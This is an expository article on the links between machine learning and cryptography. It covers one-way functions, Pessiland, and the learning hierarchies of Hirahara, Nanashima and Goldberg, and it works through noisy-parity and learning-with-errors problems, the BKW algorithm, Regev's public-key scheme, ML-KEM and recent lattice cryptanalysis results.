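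The proof uses weak learners to break pseudorandom functions, rather than gradually improving a weak learner into a strong one. Breaking these functions implies that every candidate one-way function has an inverter. The proof then uses the inverter for the universal machine to extrapolate, and so to learn agnostically. The same steps turn algorithms that only predict labels into one that generates samples.

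Such equivalences are well known when learners have unlimited running time. By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when it is agnostically learnable, and a single number, the VC dimension, determines whether it is. Hirahara and Nanashima present their theorem as a counterpart for efficient learners. They note that little of this kind was known before, apart from boosting, which combines many weak hypotheses into an accurate one.

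The equivalence concerns learning all polynomial-size circuits. Its proof starts by using a weak learner to break pseudorandom functions, but a weak learner for a smaller class might not break any. Hirahara and Nanashima would like to prove similar equivalences for smaller classes, such as constant-depth circuits with MOD_p gates, which Carmosino and colleagues can learn with queries on uniform inputs. Such equivalences could turn algorithms like this into learners that need only random examples and also work on other distributions.

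Because Pessiland would have such powerful learning algorithms, Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica". They expect its inhabitants to have extremely precise weather forecasts and highly effective recommendation systems. But they leave open whether Pessiland would allow an efficient version of Marcus Hutter's universal artificial intelligence, which has to choose good actions as well as predict. Choosing actions involves optimisation problems, which might still be hard in Pessiland.

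### Running these learners in practice

These learners run in polynomial time, but the polynomials may be very large. The extrapolator has to invert the universal machine on the entire history of the data. In the impersonation example, that history is a million messages of 1,000 bits each, or a billion bits. If the inverter's running time grew only with the square of this length, it would still take 10^18 steps, and the theorems allow far larger exponents.

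Not knowing the code also slows the learner, whose running time is exponential in the computational depth of the programs' description. For a fixed pair of programs, the exponential term is a constant factor, but Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that it could be huge. At a depth of 50, for example, a factor of 2^50 would be about 10^15. Prior knowledge of the programs reduces the running time only mildly. The number of samples does not depend on the depth.

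Above all, the learners need an inverter that few cryptographers expect to exist, because it would also factor large numbers and break every other candidate one-way function. Goldberg and colleagues think the techniques are more likely to be useful for narrower classes of rules or distributions.

So far, researchers have mostly used the impersonation theorem in the opposite direction, to prove that a system needs one-way functions. Naor and Rothblum developed it for online memory checkers, which use a small secret to detect errors in a large, untrusted memory. If an attacker could learn to predict which parts of the memory a checker reads, they could corrupt the data without being caught. Checkers that do much better than is possible against attackers with unlimited time therefore require one-way functions.

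## Where the equivalence stops: worst-case targets, known samplers and quantum data

The equivalence between learning and one-way functions concerns learners that succeed on typical targets. A PAC learner must succeed on every target, so the claim that PAC learning is hard is weaker, since it means only that each efficient learner fails on some target. Different learners may fail on different targets, and those targets may be hard to find, so they need not provide keys for a cipher.

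### Hard cases that nobody can find

An auxiliary-input one-way function formalises this weaker kind of hardness. It is a family of functions f_z, one for each string z, and anyone who has z can compute f_z quickly. For every efficient inverter, there are strings z for which it fails on random inputs to f_z. Suppose some numbers z were hard to factor but no efficient program could produce them. Squaring modulo z would then be hard to invert for those z, but nobody could use it in a cipher.

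The standard constructions still work with z as an extra input, so auxiliary-input one-way functions yield auxiliary-input pseudorandom functions. A PAC learner would break these functions, because it succeeds on every target and therefore for every z and every key. So if auxiliary-input one-way functions exist, PAC learning small circuits is hard, even with membership queries.

Nobody knows whether the converse holds, and there is evidence that it would be difficult to prove. Many proof techniques still work when every algorithm can consult an oracle, an imaginary black box, whatever the box contains. Such techniques cannot prove a claim that fails for some oracle. Hirahara and Nanashima (2021), in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, cite an oracle that Xiao constructed in 2009, with which learning on uniform inputs is hard although auxiliary-input one-way functions do not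 exist.

### Five capabilities in order of strength

Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning capabilities, listed from strongest to weakest. In each case the algorithm may take time polynomial in the size and running time of what it has to learn.

| Capability | What the algorithm must do |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Continue the output of every unknown efficient process |
| Distribution learning | Build a sampler close to the source, for every samplable source |
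| Agnostic learning | Do nearly as well as the best small circuit, for every samplable source of labelled examples |
| PAC learning | Learn every small circuit on every samplable input distribution, using membership queries |
| Weak average-case learning | Beat guessing without queries, for each samplable distribution over small circuits and each over inputs |

The five statements in Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 theorem are equivalent, but they all concern typical secrets. The first four capabilities in this table must work for every source or target, and Goldberg and colleagues show only that each capability implies the next.

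An extrapolation algorithm can learn a distribution because independent samples form a sequence whose next element always has the source's distribution. An agnostic learner is also a PAC learner, because PAC learning is the special case in which the target fits perfectly. Getting from PAC learning to weak average-case learning is less direct, since the PAC learner may make queries and the average-case learner gets only random examples. The proof uses the PAC learner to break all auxiliary-input pseudorandom functions, so no pseudorandom generators exist, and the method of Blum and colleagues then produces a learner that needs no queries.

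Weak average-case learning, the weakest of the five capabilities, is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist, apart from the usual complications about input lengths. Extrapolation, the strongest, is possible if NP is easy on average, meaning that every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that succeeds on most inputs from any samplable distribution. All five capabilities exist in "Heuristica", Impagliazzo's name for the world where NP is easy on average but P ≠ NP. In Pessiland, where NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, weak average-case learning is the only one we know to be possible.

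### Learning with the generating code in hand

The proof that distribution learning gives agnostic learning uses white-box learning, in which the learner receives the code that generates the labelled examples. "White-box" here refers to the source of the data, not to the inside of a trained model. Even with this code, new inputs may still be hard to label. Suppose a program picks two random primes and outputs their product as the input, with the second-to-last bit of the smaller prime as the label. The program has no hidden key, and anyone who reads it can generate labelled examples, but the obvious way to label a product that someone else supplies is to factor it.

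Goldberg and colleagues prove that white-box learning of the best possible predictor, with no restriction on the predictors the learner competes against, is possible exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist.

Suppose first that auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. The learner receives a circuit S that turns random bits r into an input S₀(r) and a label S₁(r). The function from r to S₀(r) is easy to compute given S, so we can treat S as the auxiliary string z, and by assumption the function has a distributional inverter. To label x, the learner uses the inverter to find nearly random bits r with S₀(r) = x, and computes S₁(r). The resulting label follows nearly the correct distribution given x, and a majority vote over many runs gives nearly the best label. This argument needs more than the absence of ordinary one-way functions, because the learner has to handle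 every circuit S, including circuits that no efficient program is likely to generate.

The proof fixes the random choices for all the runs in advance, so the final hypothesis always gives the same label to the same input. It uses enough runs for the vote to be correct on every input where the inverter is accurate and one label is clearly more likely. For 100-bit inputs, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this takes tens of millions of runs.

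Now suppose that auxiliary-input one-way functions do exist. They yield a family of generators G_z that turn n-bit seeds into 2n-bit strings. A program picks a random seed and a random position i, outputs z, i and the first i − 1 bits of the generated string as the input, and uses bit i as the label. Someone with unlimited time can break the generator by trying every seed, so by Yao's hybrid argument they can also predict the label with probability at least ½ + 1/(8n), or about 50.1% for n = 128.

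A white-box learner can get within 1/n² of the best predictor, so its efficient hypothesis is right with probability at least ½ + 1/(10n). On truly random strings, every hypothesis is right half the time, so the learner's hypothesis is an efficient test that breaks G_z. Since the learner works for every z, it breaks the whole family, which contradicts the assumption.

The unlimited predictor in this argument searches through all seeds, which no small circuit is known to do, so the argument fails if the learner only has to compete with circuits of some fixed polynomial size. Xiao asked in 2009 whether white-box learning in this easier sense would still rule out auxiliary-input one-way functions, and Goldberg and colleagues list the question as open.

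White-box learning is the missing step in the hierarchy. A distribution learner turns examples into a sampler whose code we can read. The distribution learner also breaks auxiliary-input pseudorandom functions, which makes white-box learning possible. The white-box learner then turns the sampler into a predictor.

### What follows if NP is easy on average

In 2021, Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an agnostic learner for all small circuits and all samplable input distributions, assuming that NP is easy on average. Their method tests whether the labels make the data harder to compress. Given m examples, it estimates the lengths of the shortest fast program that prints the inputs and the shortest one that prints both inputs and labels. The second program must be about m bits longer if the labels are random, but only about s bits longer if a rule with an s-bit description produced them.

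The test also works when no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best rule has a 1,000-bit description and is right 60% of the time. A program can print the labels by applying the rule and correcting its errors, and a list of the errors takes about 0.971 bits per example. For 100,000 examples, the rule and the list together take about 98,100 bits, while random labels would take 100,000. Kothari and Livni had already shown how to turn a test that detects this difference into an agnostic learner.

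The estimates come from Hirahara's earlier theorem that if NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can approximate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string. This is how an average-case assumption produces a learner that works on every target.

The inputs must still be samplable. If they were computationally deep, the program with the longer time limit could describe them more briefly, which could hide the length that the labels add. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that this restriction would be hard to remove. They constructed an oracle relative to which NP, and even the polynomial hierarchy (a tower of problem classes built on NP), is easy on average, but learning small circuits takes nearly exponential time when the inputs are uniform over certain large sets that are hard to sample from.

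In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) study the restriction to samplable inputs in its own right. They define an evasive set as one that efficient samplers almost always miss, apart from a limited number of points that a sampler can memorise. Consider rules that equal a pseudorandom function on a large evasive set and 0 elsewhere. If the inputs are samplable, an efficient learner can remember the labels it has seen, answer 0 otherwise, and be right nearly all the time. But if the inputs are uniform over the evasive set, the learner must predict a pseudorandom function on new inputs, which it cannot do.

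This separation assumes that one-way functions exist and that some large evasive sets have members that are easy to recognise. Blanc and colleagues proved the second assumption only relative to a random oracle. They needed no assumption for rules without small circuits, where they found a class that requires exponentially many examples under arbitrary distributions but only polynomially many under samplable ones.

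In 2010, Xiao constructed an oracle relative to which PAC learning small circuits is easy on samplable distributions but hard on arbitrary ones. Blanc and colleagues observe that one-way functions do not exist relative to this oracle. Techniques that work relative to every oracle therefore cannot derive one-way functions from the hardness of standard PAC learning.

In 2021, nobody knew whether even distribution learning would be possible if NP were easy on average. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, proved that extrapolation, the strongest capability in the table, is possible under that assumption. Their algorithm needs only an efficient way to estimate the description length of every string x as a value between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n).

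The algorithm predicts the output of every s-bit program that runs in time t, whereas the 2023 extrapolation method worked for typical secrets. The first version runs in time polynomial in t, but it needs about s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) rounds for n-bit symbols. With s = 1,000, one-bit symbols and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 10^14 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A second version takes O(s/(ε²δ)) rounds, or about a million in the same example, but it must know the total number of rounds in advance, and its running time is t^O(1/δ).

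The 2021 learner is still more general in one respect. It allows the labels to follow any function, while the agnostic learner in the table assumes that an efficient process generates both the inputs and the labels. Hirahara and Nanashima left open whether agnostic learning in the more general sense reduces to extrapolation.

Without relying on any unproved assumption, they also characterised the bit sequences that an efficient algorithm can predict. Their criterion divides a sequence of N bits into short blocks and describes each block with a fast program that can read the earlier ones. An efficient algorithm can predict the next bit to any constant accuracy exactly when, for every ε > 0, some constant block length brings the expected total description length within εN bits of the source's entropy. A single family of polynomial-time algorithms predicts all such sources, although Hirahara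 and Nanashima concede that it may be too slow to use.

### Obstacles to NP-hardness

If PAC learning of small circuits were NP-hard, its difficulty would follow from the standard worst-case assumption about NP, without cryptographic assumptions. The usual proof would be a reduction, a procedure that solves an NP problem with the help of a learner. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao studied reductions to improper learning that translate each NP instance into one learning problem, or into several that are all fixed before the learner answers any of them. They showed that if such a reduction existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely.

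Because of the 2021 learner, a proof that learning small circuits on samplable distributions is NP-hard would also rule out Heuristica, which nobody knows how to do. If this learning problem were NP-hard, the learner would solve NP problems in the worst case whenever NP was easy on average.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* avoids the 2008 obstacle by limiting the number of examples. Each rule in its class corresponds to a logical formula φ with n variables. Given φ and a position i as input, the rule returns the ith bit of an encoded solution to φ, or of an encoded string of zeros if φ has no solution. It returns 0 on inputs that contain any other formula. The encoding uses an error-correcting code, so most of the encoded bits are enough to recover the whole solution.

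A learner with unlimited time needs only one example that contains φ, because it can solve the formula. An efficient learner given O(n) examples can read most of the encoded solution from them and decode it. But an efficient learner that needed only 20 examples could be used to solve φ. We would run it on each of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sets of labels, decode its hypotheses and check whether any of them gives a solution. In general, if efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve NP problems, no efficient learner can learn from O(log n) examples.

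This was the first NP-hardness result for improper learning of a class of small circuits. The result doesn't lead to cryptography, though, because the class becomes easy to learn with enough data, and someone attacking a cipher can often collect more examples.

### The narrow gap around Pessiland

*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) expresses the difference between the average-case hardness of NP and the existence of one-way functions as a difference in how accurately a learner can estimate the length of the best short program.

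The learner receives labelled examples and a number s, and must distinguish two cases. In one, some fast s-bit program predicts almost all the labels. In the other, no program of up to σ·s bits does much better than guessing. A larger σ makes the task easier because it moves the two cases further apart.

The critical value of σ depends on the example source's advice complexity, ℓ. This is the number of bits of advice a fixed algorithm needs to produce a sample, where the advice can depend on the algorithm's random bits. For example, suppose a source outputs (x, f(x)) for random x, where f is a completely random function. A full description of f takes 2^n bits, but the algorithm can choose x using its random bits and then needs only the one bit f(x) as advice, so ℓ = 1.

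Hirahara and Nanashima proved two equivalences for large ℓ:

- With σ = ℓ^(1−o(1)), the task is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average.
- With σ = C·ℓ for a certain constant C, it is hard on average exactly when infinitely-often one-way functions exist.

Pessiland therefore exists exactly when the task is hard with the first factor for some samplable distribution over instances and easy with the second factor for every such distribution. The o(1) in the exponent shrinks towards zero as ℓ grows. If it were 0.1 at ℓ = 1,000,000, the first factor would be about 250,000, compared with a million times C for the second. Earlier characterisations left much wider gaps. In one, the hardness of NP corresponded to a sublinear time limit and one-way functions to a polynomial one.

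To rule out Pessiland, it would be enough to show that the task is hard on average with the second factor whenever NP is hard on average. But Hirahara and Nanashima warn that this requires new ideas. They derived the first equivalence from a problem about monotone formulas, which contain ANDs and ORs but no NOTs. The problem is to satisfy as many of a large set of these formulas as possible, each with at most ℓ occurrences of variables, while keeping the total weight of the true variables small. They proved that approximating the smallest weight to within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)) is NP-hard.

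At a factor of O(ℓ), this problem is in coAM, so a short interactive proof can convince a randomised verifier that no light assignment works. If the problem were still NP-hard at that factor, every NP problem would have such proofs that no solution exists, and the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse. So we can't expect to close the gap by improving this hardness result. Hirahara and Nanashima think the small gap suggests that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but they do not claim to be close to a proof.

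### Cryptography with quantum states

One-way functions take and return ordinary strings. Some quantum cryptography instead uses functions that output quantum states, and it might be secure even if one-way functions do not exist. For example, a one-way state generator turns a random key into a quantum state. An adversary who receives copies of the state should be unable to find any key that produces a similar state. Even an algorithm that solves all NP problems might not help the adversary, because its input must be a string, not an unknown quantum state.

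This kind of cryptography has its own matching learning problem. Hiroka and Hsieh (2024), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Efficiently Generatable Pure States*, consider a learner that knows an efficient procedure for preparing states from keys. The learner receives many copies of one state and must find a key that produces nearly the same state. They observed that this is hard on average exactly when one-way state generators with pure outputs exist. (A pure state is a single definite quantum state, and a mixed state is a random mixture of them.)

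As with ordinary data, polynomially many copies contain enough information to learn the state, but the known methods are slow. Hiroka and Hsieh's learner measures the copies and looks for a key that makes the results most likely. To do this efficiently, it needs an oracle for PP, a class of problems that contains NP and is probably much harder. Hiroka and Hsieh found no comparable upper bound for mixed states.

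Researchers have proposed only a few concrete candidates for quantum cryptography without one-way functions, and some of them have turned out to imply one-way functions after all. Gulati, Khurana and Tomer (2026), in *How Not to Build Microcrypt*, showed this for Hamiltonian Phase States, a prominent candidate. ("Microcrypt" is the name for cryptography that could survive even if NP were easy.)

Their argument applies whenever someone with the key can efficiently calculate the state's amplitudes, the complex numbers that determine the probabilities of measurement results. The attacker measures copies of the state and can then calculate how likely any given key would be to produce the observed results. Finding a good key becomes an NP search problem, so an NP oracle is enough, rather than the stronger PP oracle. If an ordinary program with the key can also simulate measurements of the state,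 a distributional inverter can replace the search, and the generator's security implies that one-way functions exist. Gulati and colleagues also list several constructions that their attacks do not break.

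## Noisy linear equations as a learning problem and as encryption

The duality concerns all efficiently computable rules at once, but building a cipher requires a specific class of rules that is hard to learn for typical keys. Parity functions with noisy labels are among the simplest candidates. Anyone can find the rule with school algebra if all the labels are correct, but no published algorithm finds it in polynomial time when a quarter of them are wrong. A related problem, with larger numbers instead of bits, underlies ML-KEM, a new US standard for setting up encryption keys, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

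### The two problems

In learning parity with noise (LPN), a secret string s of n bits marks the positions that a parity function counts. Each example is a random n-bit string a with the label

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod 2),

where e is 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise. The noise rate η is below ½, and the task is to find s.

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, has the same form with a larger modulus q. The entries of a and s are whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and

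b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

where e is small compared with q, usually a rounded draw from a normal distribution. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four unknowns that begins

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17).

The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). It makes the left side 262, which is 7 modulo 17, so the error in this equation is 1. LPN is the special case q = 2.

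### How adding equations compounds the noise

Take a parity of four bits and these noiseless examples:

| Equation | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 |
| C | 0011 | 0 |
| D | 0111 | 0 |

Gaussian elimination adds equations together until only one unknown is left. Here B + D gives 0001 with label 1, so s₄ = 1. Similarly, B + C + D gives s₃ = 1, C + D gives s₂ = 0, and A + C + D gives s₁ = 1, so the secret is 1011.

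If the label of D flips from 0 to 1, every bit comes out wrong, because D appears in all four sums, and the answer becomes 0100. This answer fits all four labels, so the four equations don't reveal the error. A fifth equation might expose a contradiction, but it wouldn't show which label was wrong.

With random noise, we can calculate how quickly sums become useless. Write +1 for a correct label and −1 for a flipped one. The average of this sign is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. A sum of k labels is correct when an even number of them are flipped, which is when the product of their signs is +1. The flips are independent, so the average of the product is (1 − 2η)^k, and the sum is correct with probability

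½ + ½(1 − 2η)^k.

The sum of k labels has bias (1 − 2η)^k. At η = ¼, a single label is right 75% of the time, a sum of two 62.5% and a sum of three about 56%. With n random equations, elimination typically adds about n/2 of them to isolate one bit of the secret. For n = 120, that leaves a bias of 2^−60. Detecting this bias takes about 2^120 repetitions with fresh equations, which is also the number of possible secrets.

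As with pseudorandom functions, the difficulty is not a lack of data. The true parity agrees with about 75% of the labels and any other parity with about 50%, so for n = 120, about 3,000 examples are almost certainly enough to determine which parity is the true one.

Someone could also pick 120 equations at random, solve them, and check the answer on other examples. This works if none of the 120 labels is wrong, which happens about once in 10^15 attempts.

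### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

To do better, we need to isolate a bit by adding together only a few equations. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to do this by starting with a huge number of equations, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003). For n = 120, the method can work as follows.

1. Cut each input into four blocks of 30 bits, and collect 4 · 2^30 examples, about 4 billion.
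2. Group the examples by their last block. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others, and discard it. Every remaining example now has zeros in its last block and is a sum of two originals.
3. Do the same for the third block, then for the second. Each round discards at most 2^30 examples, so at least 2^30 are left. Each is a sum of eight originals and has zeros everywhere outside its first block.
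4. Look for the input 1000…0. With 2^30 random examples and 2^30 possible first blocks, it turns up about 63% of the time. Its label is a guess at s₁.
5. Repeat with fresh examples and take the majority of the guesses. To find the other bits, shift the positions and start again.

The grouping never uses the labels, so the noise in them stays random and the formula for the bias applies. At η = ¼, a sum of eight labels has a bias of 1/256, and telling which value is more common takes on the order of 256² runs.

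Using fewer blocks means adding up fewer examples, so each guess is more reliable. But the blocks are longer, so it takes more examples to find two that match on a block. The table shows this trade-off for n = 120 and η = ¼, ignoring constant factors in the number of runs.

| Blocks | Examples per run | Labels per sum | Guess is right | Runs | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^18 | 2 | 62.5% | 16 | 4 × 10^19 |
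| 3 | 3 × 10^12 | 4 | 53.1% | 256 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^9 | 8 | 50.2% | 65,536 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^7 | 16 | 50.0008% | 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^17 |

In general, about ½ log n blocks of 2n/log n bits each work well, and the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n). This is a modest improvement over 2^n, but it gives a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities that depend only on the first O(log n · log log n) bits of the input, where trying every secret would take more than polynomial time.

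Much shorter sums usually exist, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman point out that if an algorithm could find nearly the smallest set of examples with a given sum, noisy parities would be learnable in time 2^O(√n).

An attacker may not be able to collect 10^14 examples that use the same secret. Lyubashevsky reduced the requirement to n^(1+ε) examples by adding random groups of them together to make new ones. The new examples are noisier, and the running time rises to 2^O(n/log log n). With only O(n) examples, the best known attacks at a constant noise rate take exponential time. Regev explains that the block method takes 2^O(n) time and examples for LWE because each entry has q possible values, which makes matches rarer.

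### From finding the secret to a cipher

A cipher's secret must be hard to find, and its output should also look random. We therefore need to know that telling noisy equations from random ones is as hard as solving them.

An efficient test that distinguishes LPN examples from random strings with random labels can be used to recover the secret s one bit at a time. To find out whether s₁ is 0, we replace the first bit of every a with a random bit and leave the labels unchanged. If s₁ = 0, the labels never depended on that bit, so the results are still LPN examples. If s₁ = 1, each label is now equally likely to be right or wrong, so the results are random strings with random labels. We run the test to learn which case holds, then do the same for the other n − 1 bits.

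For LWE, we guess a value g for s₁, add a random number r to a₁, and add r·g to b. If the guess is correct, the result is still a genuine LWE equation, but if it is wrong and q is prime, b becomes uniformly random. Trying q guesses for each of the n entries takes nq experiments, although there are q^n possible secrets.

The test doesn't have to work for every secret either. If we pick a random t and add a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ to each label, examples for s become examples for s + t, which is a uniformly random secret. We can keep trying new values of t until the test works, then subtract t from the answer. So for these rules, if the worst-case secrets are hard to find, almost all secrets are.

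A weak learner would serve as such a test, as it does for pseudorandom functions, so anyone with a weak learner for noisy parities could recover the secret.

This gives a private-key cipher. Two people share s. To send a bit m, the sender picks a random a and a noise bit e, and transmits a together with

c = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e + m (mod 2).

The recipient subtracts the part that depends on s and gets m + e, which is wrong with probability η. At η = ¼, sending each bit 101 times with fresh randomness and taking the majority brings the error rate below one in a million. To an eavesdropper, everything added to m looks like a uniformly random bit, so c does too.

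### Regev's public-key scheme

In this cipher, an ordinary example is an encryption of 0, and the sum of two encryptions of 0 is a noisier encryption of 0. The owner of s can therefore publish a list of examples, and a sender who doesn't know s can encrypt a message by adding up a random selection from the list and then adding the message.

With LPN at η = ¼, a sum of 60 labels would be almost pure noise, so the recipient couldn't decrypt it. This is less of a problem with LWE because its errors are small positive and negative numbers that partly cancel, which keeps their sum well below q.

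Take q = 101, two unknowns and the secret s = (7, 20). Suppose the public key consists of these four equations.

| | a | Exact value | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (31, 64) | 83 | +1 | 84 |
| 2 | (58, 9) | 81 | −1 | 80 |
| 3 | (12, 77) | 8 | +1 | 9 |
| 4 | (90, 45) | 15 | −1 | 14 |

The sender sees only the columns a and b. To encrypt a 1, she picks a random subset of the equations, say 1, 3 and 4. Modulo 101, their inputs add up to (32, 85) and their labels add up to 6. She adds 50, which is q/2 rounded down, to the label sum and sends (32, 85) with 56. To encrypt a 0, she would send (32, 85) with 6.

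The recipient computes 32 · 7 + 85 · 20 = 1,924, which is 5 modulo 101, and subtracts it from 56 to get 51. This is closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1. The extra 1 is the sum of the three errors. Decryption fails only if the errors add up to more than about q/4.

Anyone could break the toy version by trying all 16 subsets. Regev's parameters are a prime q between n² and 2n² and about 1.1 · n · log q equations. For n = 256, that means roughly 4,500 equations, a public key of more than 2 megabytes, and more than 4,000 bits of ciphertext per message bit.

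The security proof first replaces the public key with a completely random one that contains no secret. There are far more subsets of the 4,500 equations than possible sums, so with this key a random subset's sum is almost uniformly distributed and hides the message even from someone with unlimited time. An attacker who could guess messages encrypted with real public keys better than chance could therefore tell real keys from random ones, and so solve LWE.

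### Public keys from noisy parities

In 2003, Alekhnovich built a public-key scheme from LPN by lowering the noise rate to about 1/√n. The sender then adds up only about √n equations, so on average about one label in the sum is wrong. With n = 10,000, the sum of 100 labels with an error rate of 1% has a bias of 0.98^100, or about 0.13, and the recipient can recover the message from repeated encryptions. But there are too few possible sums of 100 equations for one to look random to an attacker with unlimited time, so the proof has to use the hardness of noisy parities again to show that an efficient attacker can't tell a sum from random.

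The low noise also helps attackers. They can pick 10,000 equations and hope that all the labels are right. This works with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. At a noise rate of ¼, a system with 350 unknowns would give about the same odds. In general, this attack takes about e^√n attempts against Alekhnovich's scheme, while at a constant noise rate the number of attempts is exponential in n.

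Other noise distributions may not make this scheme much more secure. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* considers a general form of the scheme that covers many noise distributions. It shows that, under a conjecture in additive combinatorics, an attack in time 2^O(√n) works against every version with a small enough decryption error, where n is the larger of the key and ciphertext sizes.

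### What the hardness of LWE rests on

The evidence that LWE is hard is unusual, because an algorithm for random instances would also solve the hardest instances of certain geometric problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of n given vectors. In two dimensions, it is a regular grid. In hundreds of dimensions, short generating vectors are hard to find if we know only long, nearly parallel ones.

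Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm that estimates the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. The quantum algorithm would also find n short, linearly independent vectors in the lattice. The proof requires the errors in the LWE instances to have a standard deviation of at least about 2√n.

The central step turns the search for the nearest lattice point into LWE. Regev explains it with the lattice of whole-number points, where the problem is trivial but the mechanism is the same. In one dimension, suppose the given point is 347.1 and q = 10. Multiplying the point by a random whole number, say 13, gives 4,512.3, which rounds to 4,512. The last digit of this result is 2, and the last digit of the multiplier is 3. The secret is 7, the last digit of the nearest lattice point, 347. Since 3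 · 7 ends in 1, the pair (3, 2) is an LWE example with an error of 1. Other multipliers give more examples, from which an LWE algorithm finds the 7. Subtracting 7 from 347.1 and dividing by 10 gives 34.01, and the same procedure finds the next digit.

In a general lattice, the multipliers are random points of a related lattice, called the dual. Long multipliers are easy to generate but enlarge the error, so we need short ones, which are hard to generate. Regev's quantum step uses the nearest-point algorithm to produce slightly shorter multipliers, which in turn allow the nearest-point algorithm to handle points farther from the lattice. After polynomially many rounds, the multipliers are the short vectors we wanted.

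In 2009, Peikert found a reduction that needs no quantum computer, but it requires either a modulus exponential in n, which makes encryption inefficient, or a less standard assumption about lattices. In *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues later gave a non-quantum reduction for a polynomial modulus.

Approximating short vectors to within a polynomial factor is probably not NP-hard, so these theorems don't rule out Pessiland. They do mean that LWE is hard for typical keys as long as approximating short vectors is hard for some lattices, which is why learning theorists use LWE to show that several standard learning tasks are hard.

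The known guarantees for LPN are weaker, because Regev's proof requires a modulus of at least about √n. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing* assumes that correcting errors in certain codes is hard in the worst case, at an error rate of about (log² n)/n. Polynomial-time algorithms work at rates close to this, so the assumption is fairly strong. It implies that LPN is hard at a noise rate of ½ − 1/O(n⁴), where the labels are hardly better than coin flips. A later reduction covers rates such as Alekhnovich's 1/√n, but it assumes that two worst-case problems about the same code are simultaneously hard.

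### The structured equations in ML-KEM

Plain LWE needs large keys because every equation has n random coefficients. Ring-LWE saves space by using each random vector several times. From (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), it makes four equations with the coefficients

(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), (a₂, a₃, a₄, −a₁), (a₃, a₄, −a₁, −a₂) and (a₄, −a₁, −a₂, −a₃).

ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, arranges blocks of this kind in a square grid. The result is called module-LWE. The smallest version has 512 unknowns and q = 3,329, and it derives all 262,144 coefficients from 1,024 random numbers. The unknowns and the errors in its public key lie between −3 and 3.

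Regev's theorem does not cover this choice. With 512 unknowns, it would require errors with a standard deviation of about 45, but the errors in the smallest version of ML-KEM have a standard deviation of about 1.2. Proofs for ring-LWE also assume that problems are hard on lattices with a matching symmetry, and Regev's survey raised the possibility that they are easier on such lattices than on general ones. In practice, designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the known attacks would take, as *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) explains.

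Two results from late 2026 suggest that the small errors and the structure matter at very large sizes. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, Gao, Han and Hu (2026) claim an algorithm for ordinary computers that exploits the small secrets and errors. It would recover the secret in time 2^((1/2+o(1))·n/ln ln n) if ML-KEM's number of unknowns n grows while its secrets and errors stay small. Earlier algorithms of this type needed more than n equations or did not cover structured LWE. The gain over exponential time is slight, because ln ln n is about 1.8 for n = 512 and reaches 3 only when n is about 500 million. Gao and colleagues, who used AI models to develop and draft the work, do not claim to weaken ML-KEM at its current sizes.

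At the end of November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by its unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for structured problems, including ring-LWE and module-LWE. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if the parameters grow in a certain way, and that Anthropic also published a formal version of the main claims for a proof-checking program. A group of cryptographers who assessed the work said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group expects others to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence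 in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

### Training neural networks to solve LWE

Claude's algorithm is a mathematical method that would work on any key. Another line of research trains a neural network on examples generated with a single secret, then tries to extract the secret from the trained network. *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do this for LWE, using a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

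The network receives a and learns to predict b. If its predictions are better than chance, they must depend on s. For a secret made of 0s and 1s, the attacker compares the predictions for a and for a copy of a with q/2 added to the first entry. The true labels differ by about q/2 if s₁ = 1, and only by noise if s₁ = 0. Averaging over many inputs reveals s₁, even if the network is usually inaccurate. These attacks thus use a weak learner to recover the secret, much as the proof for LPN does, but by querying the trained network.

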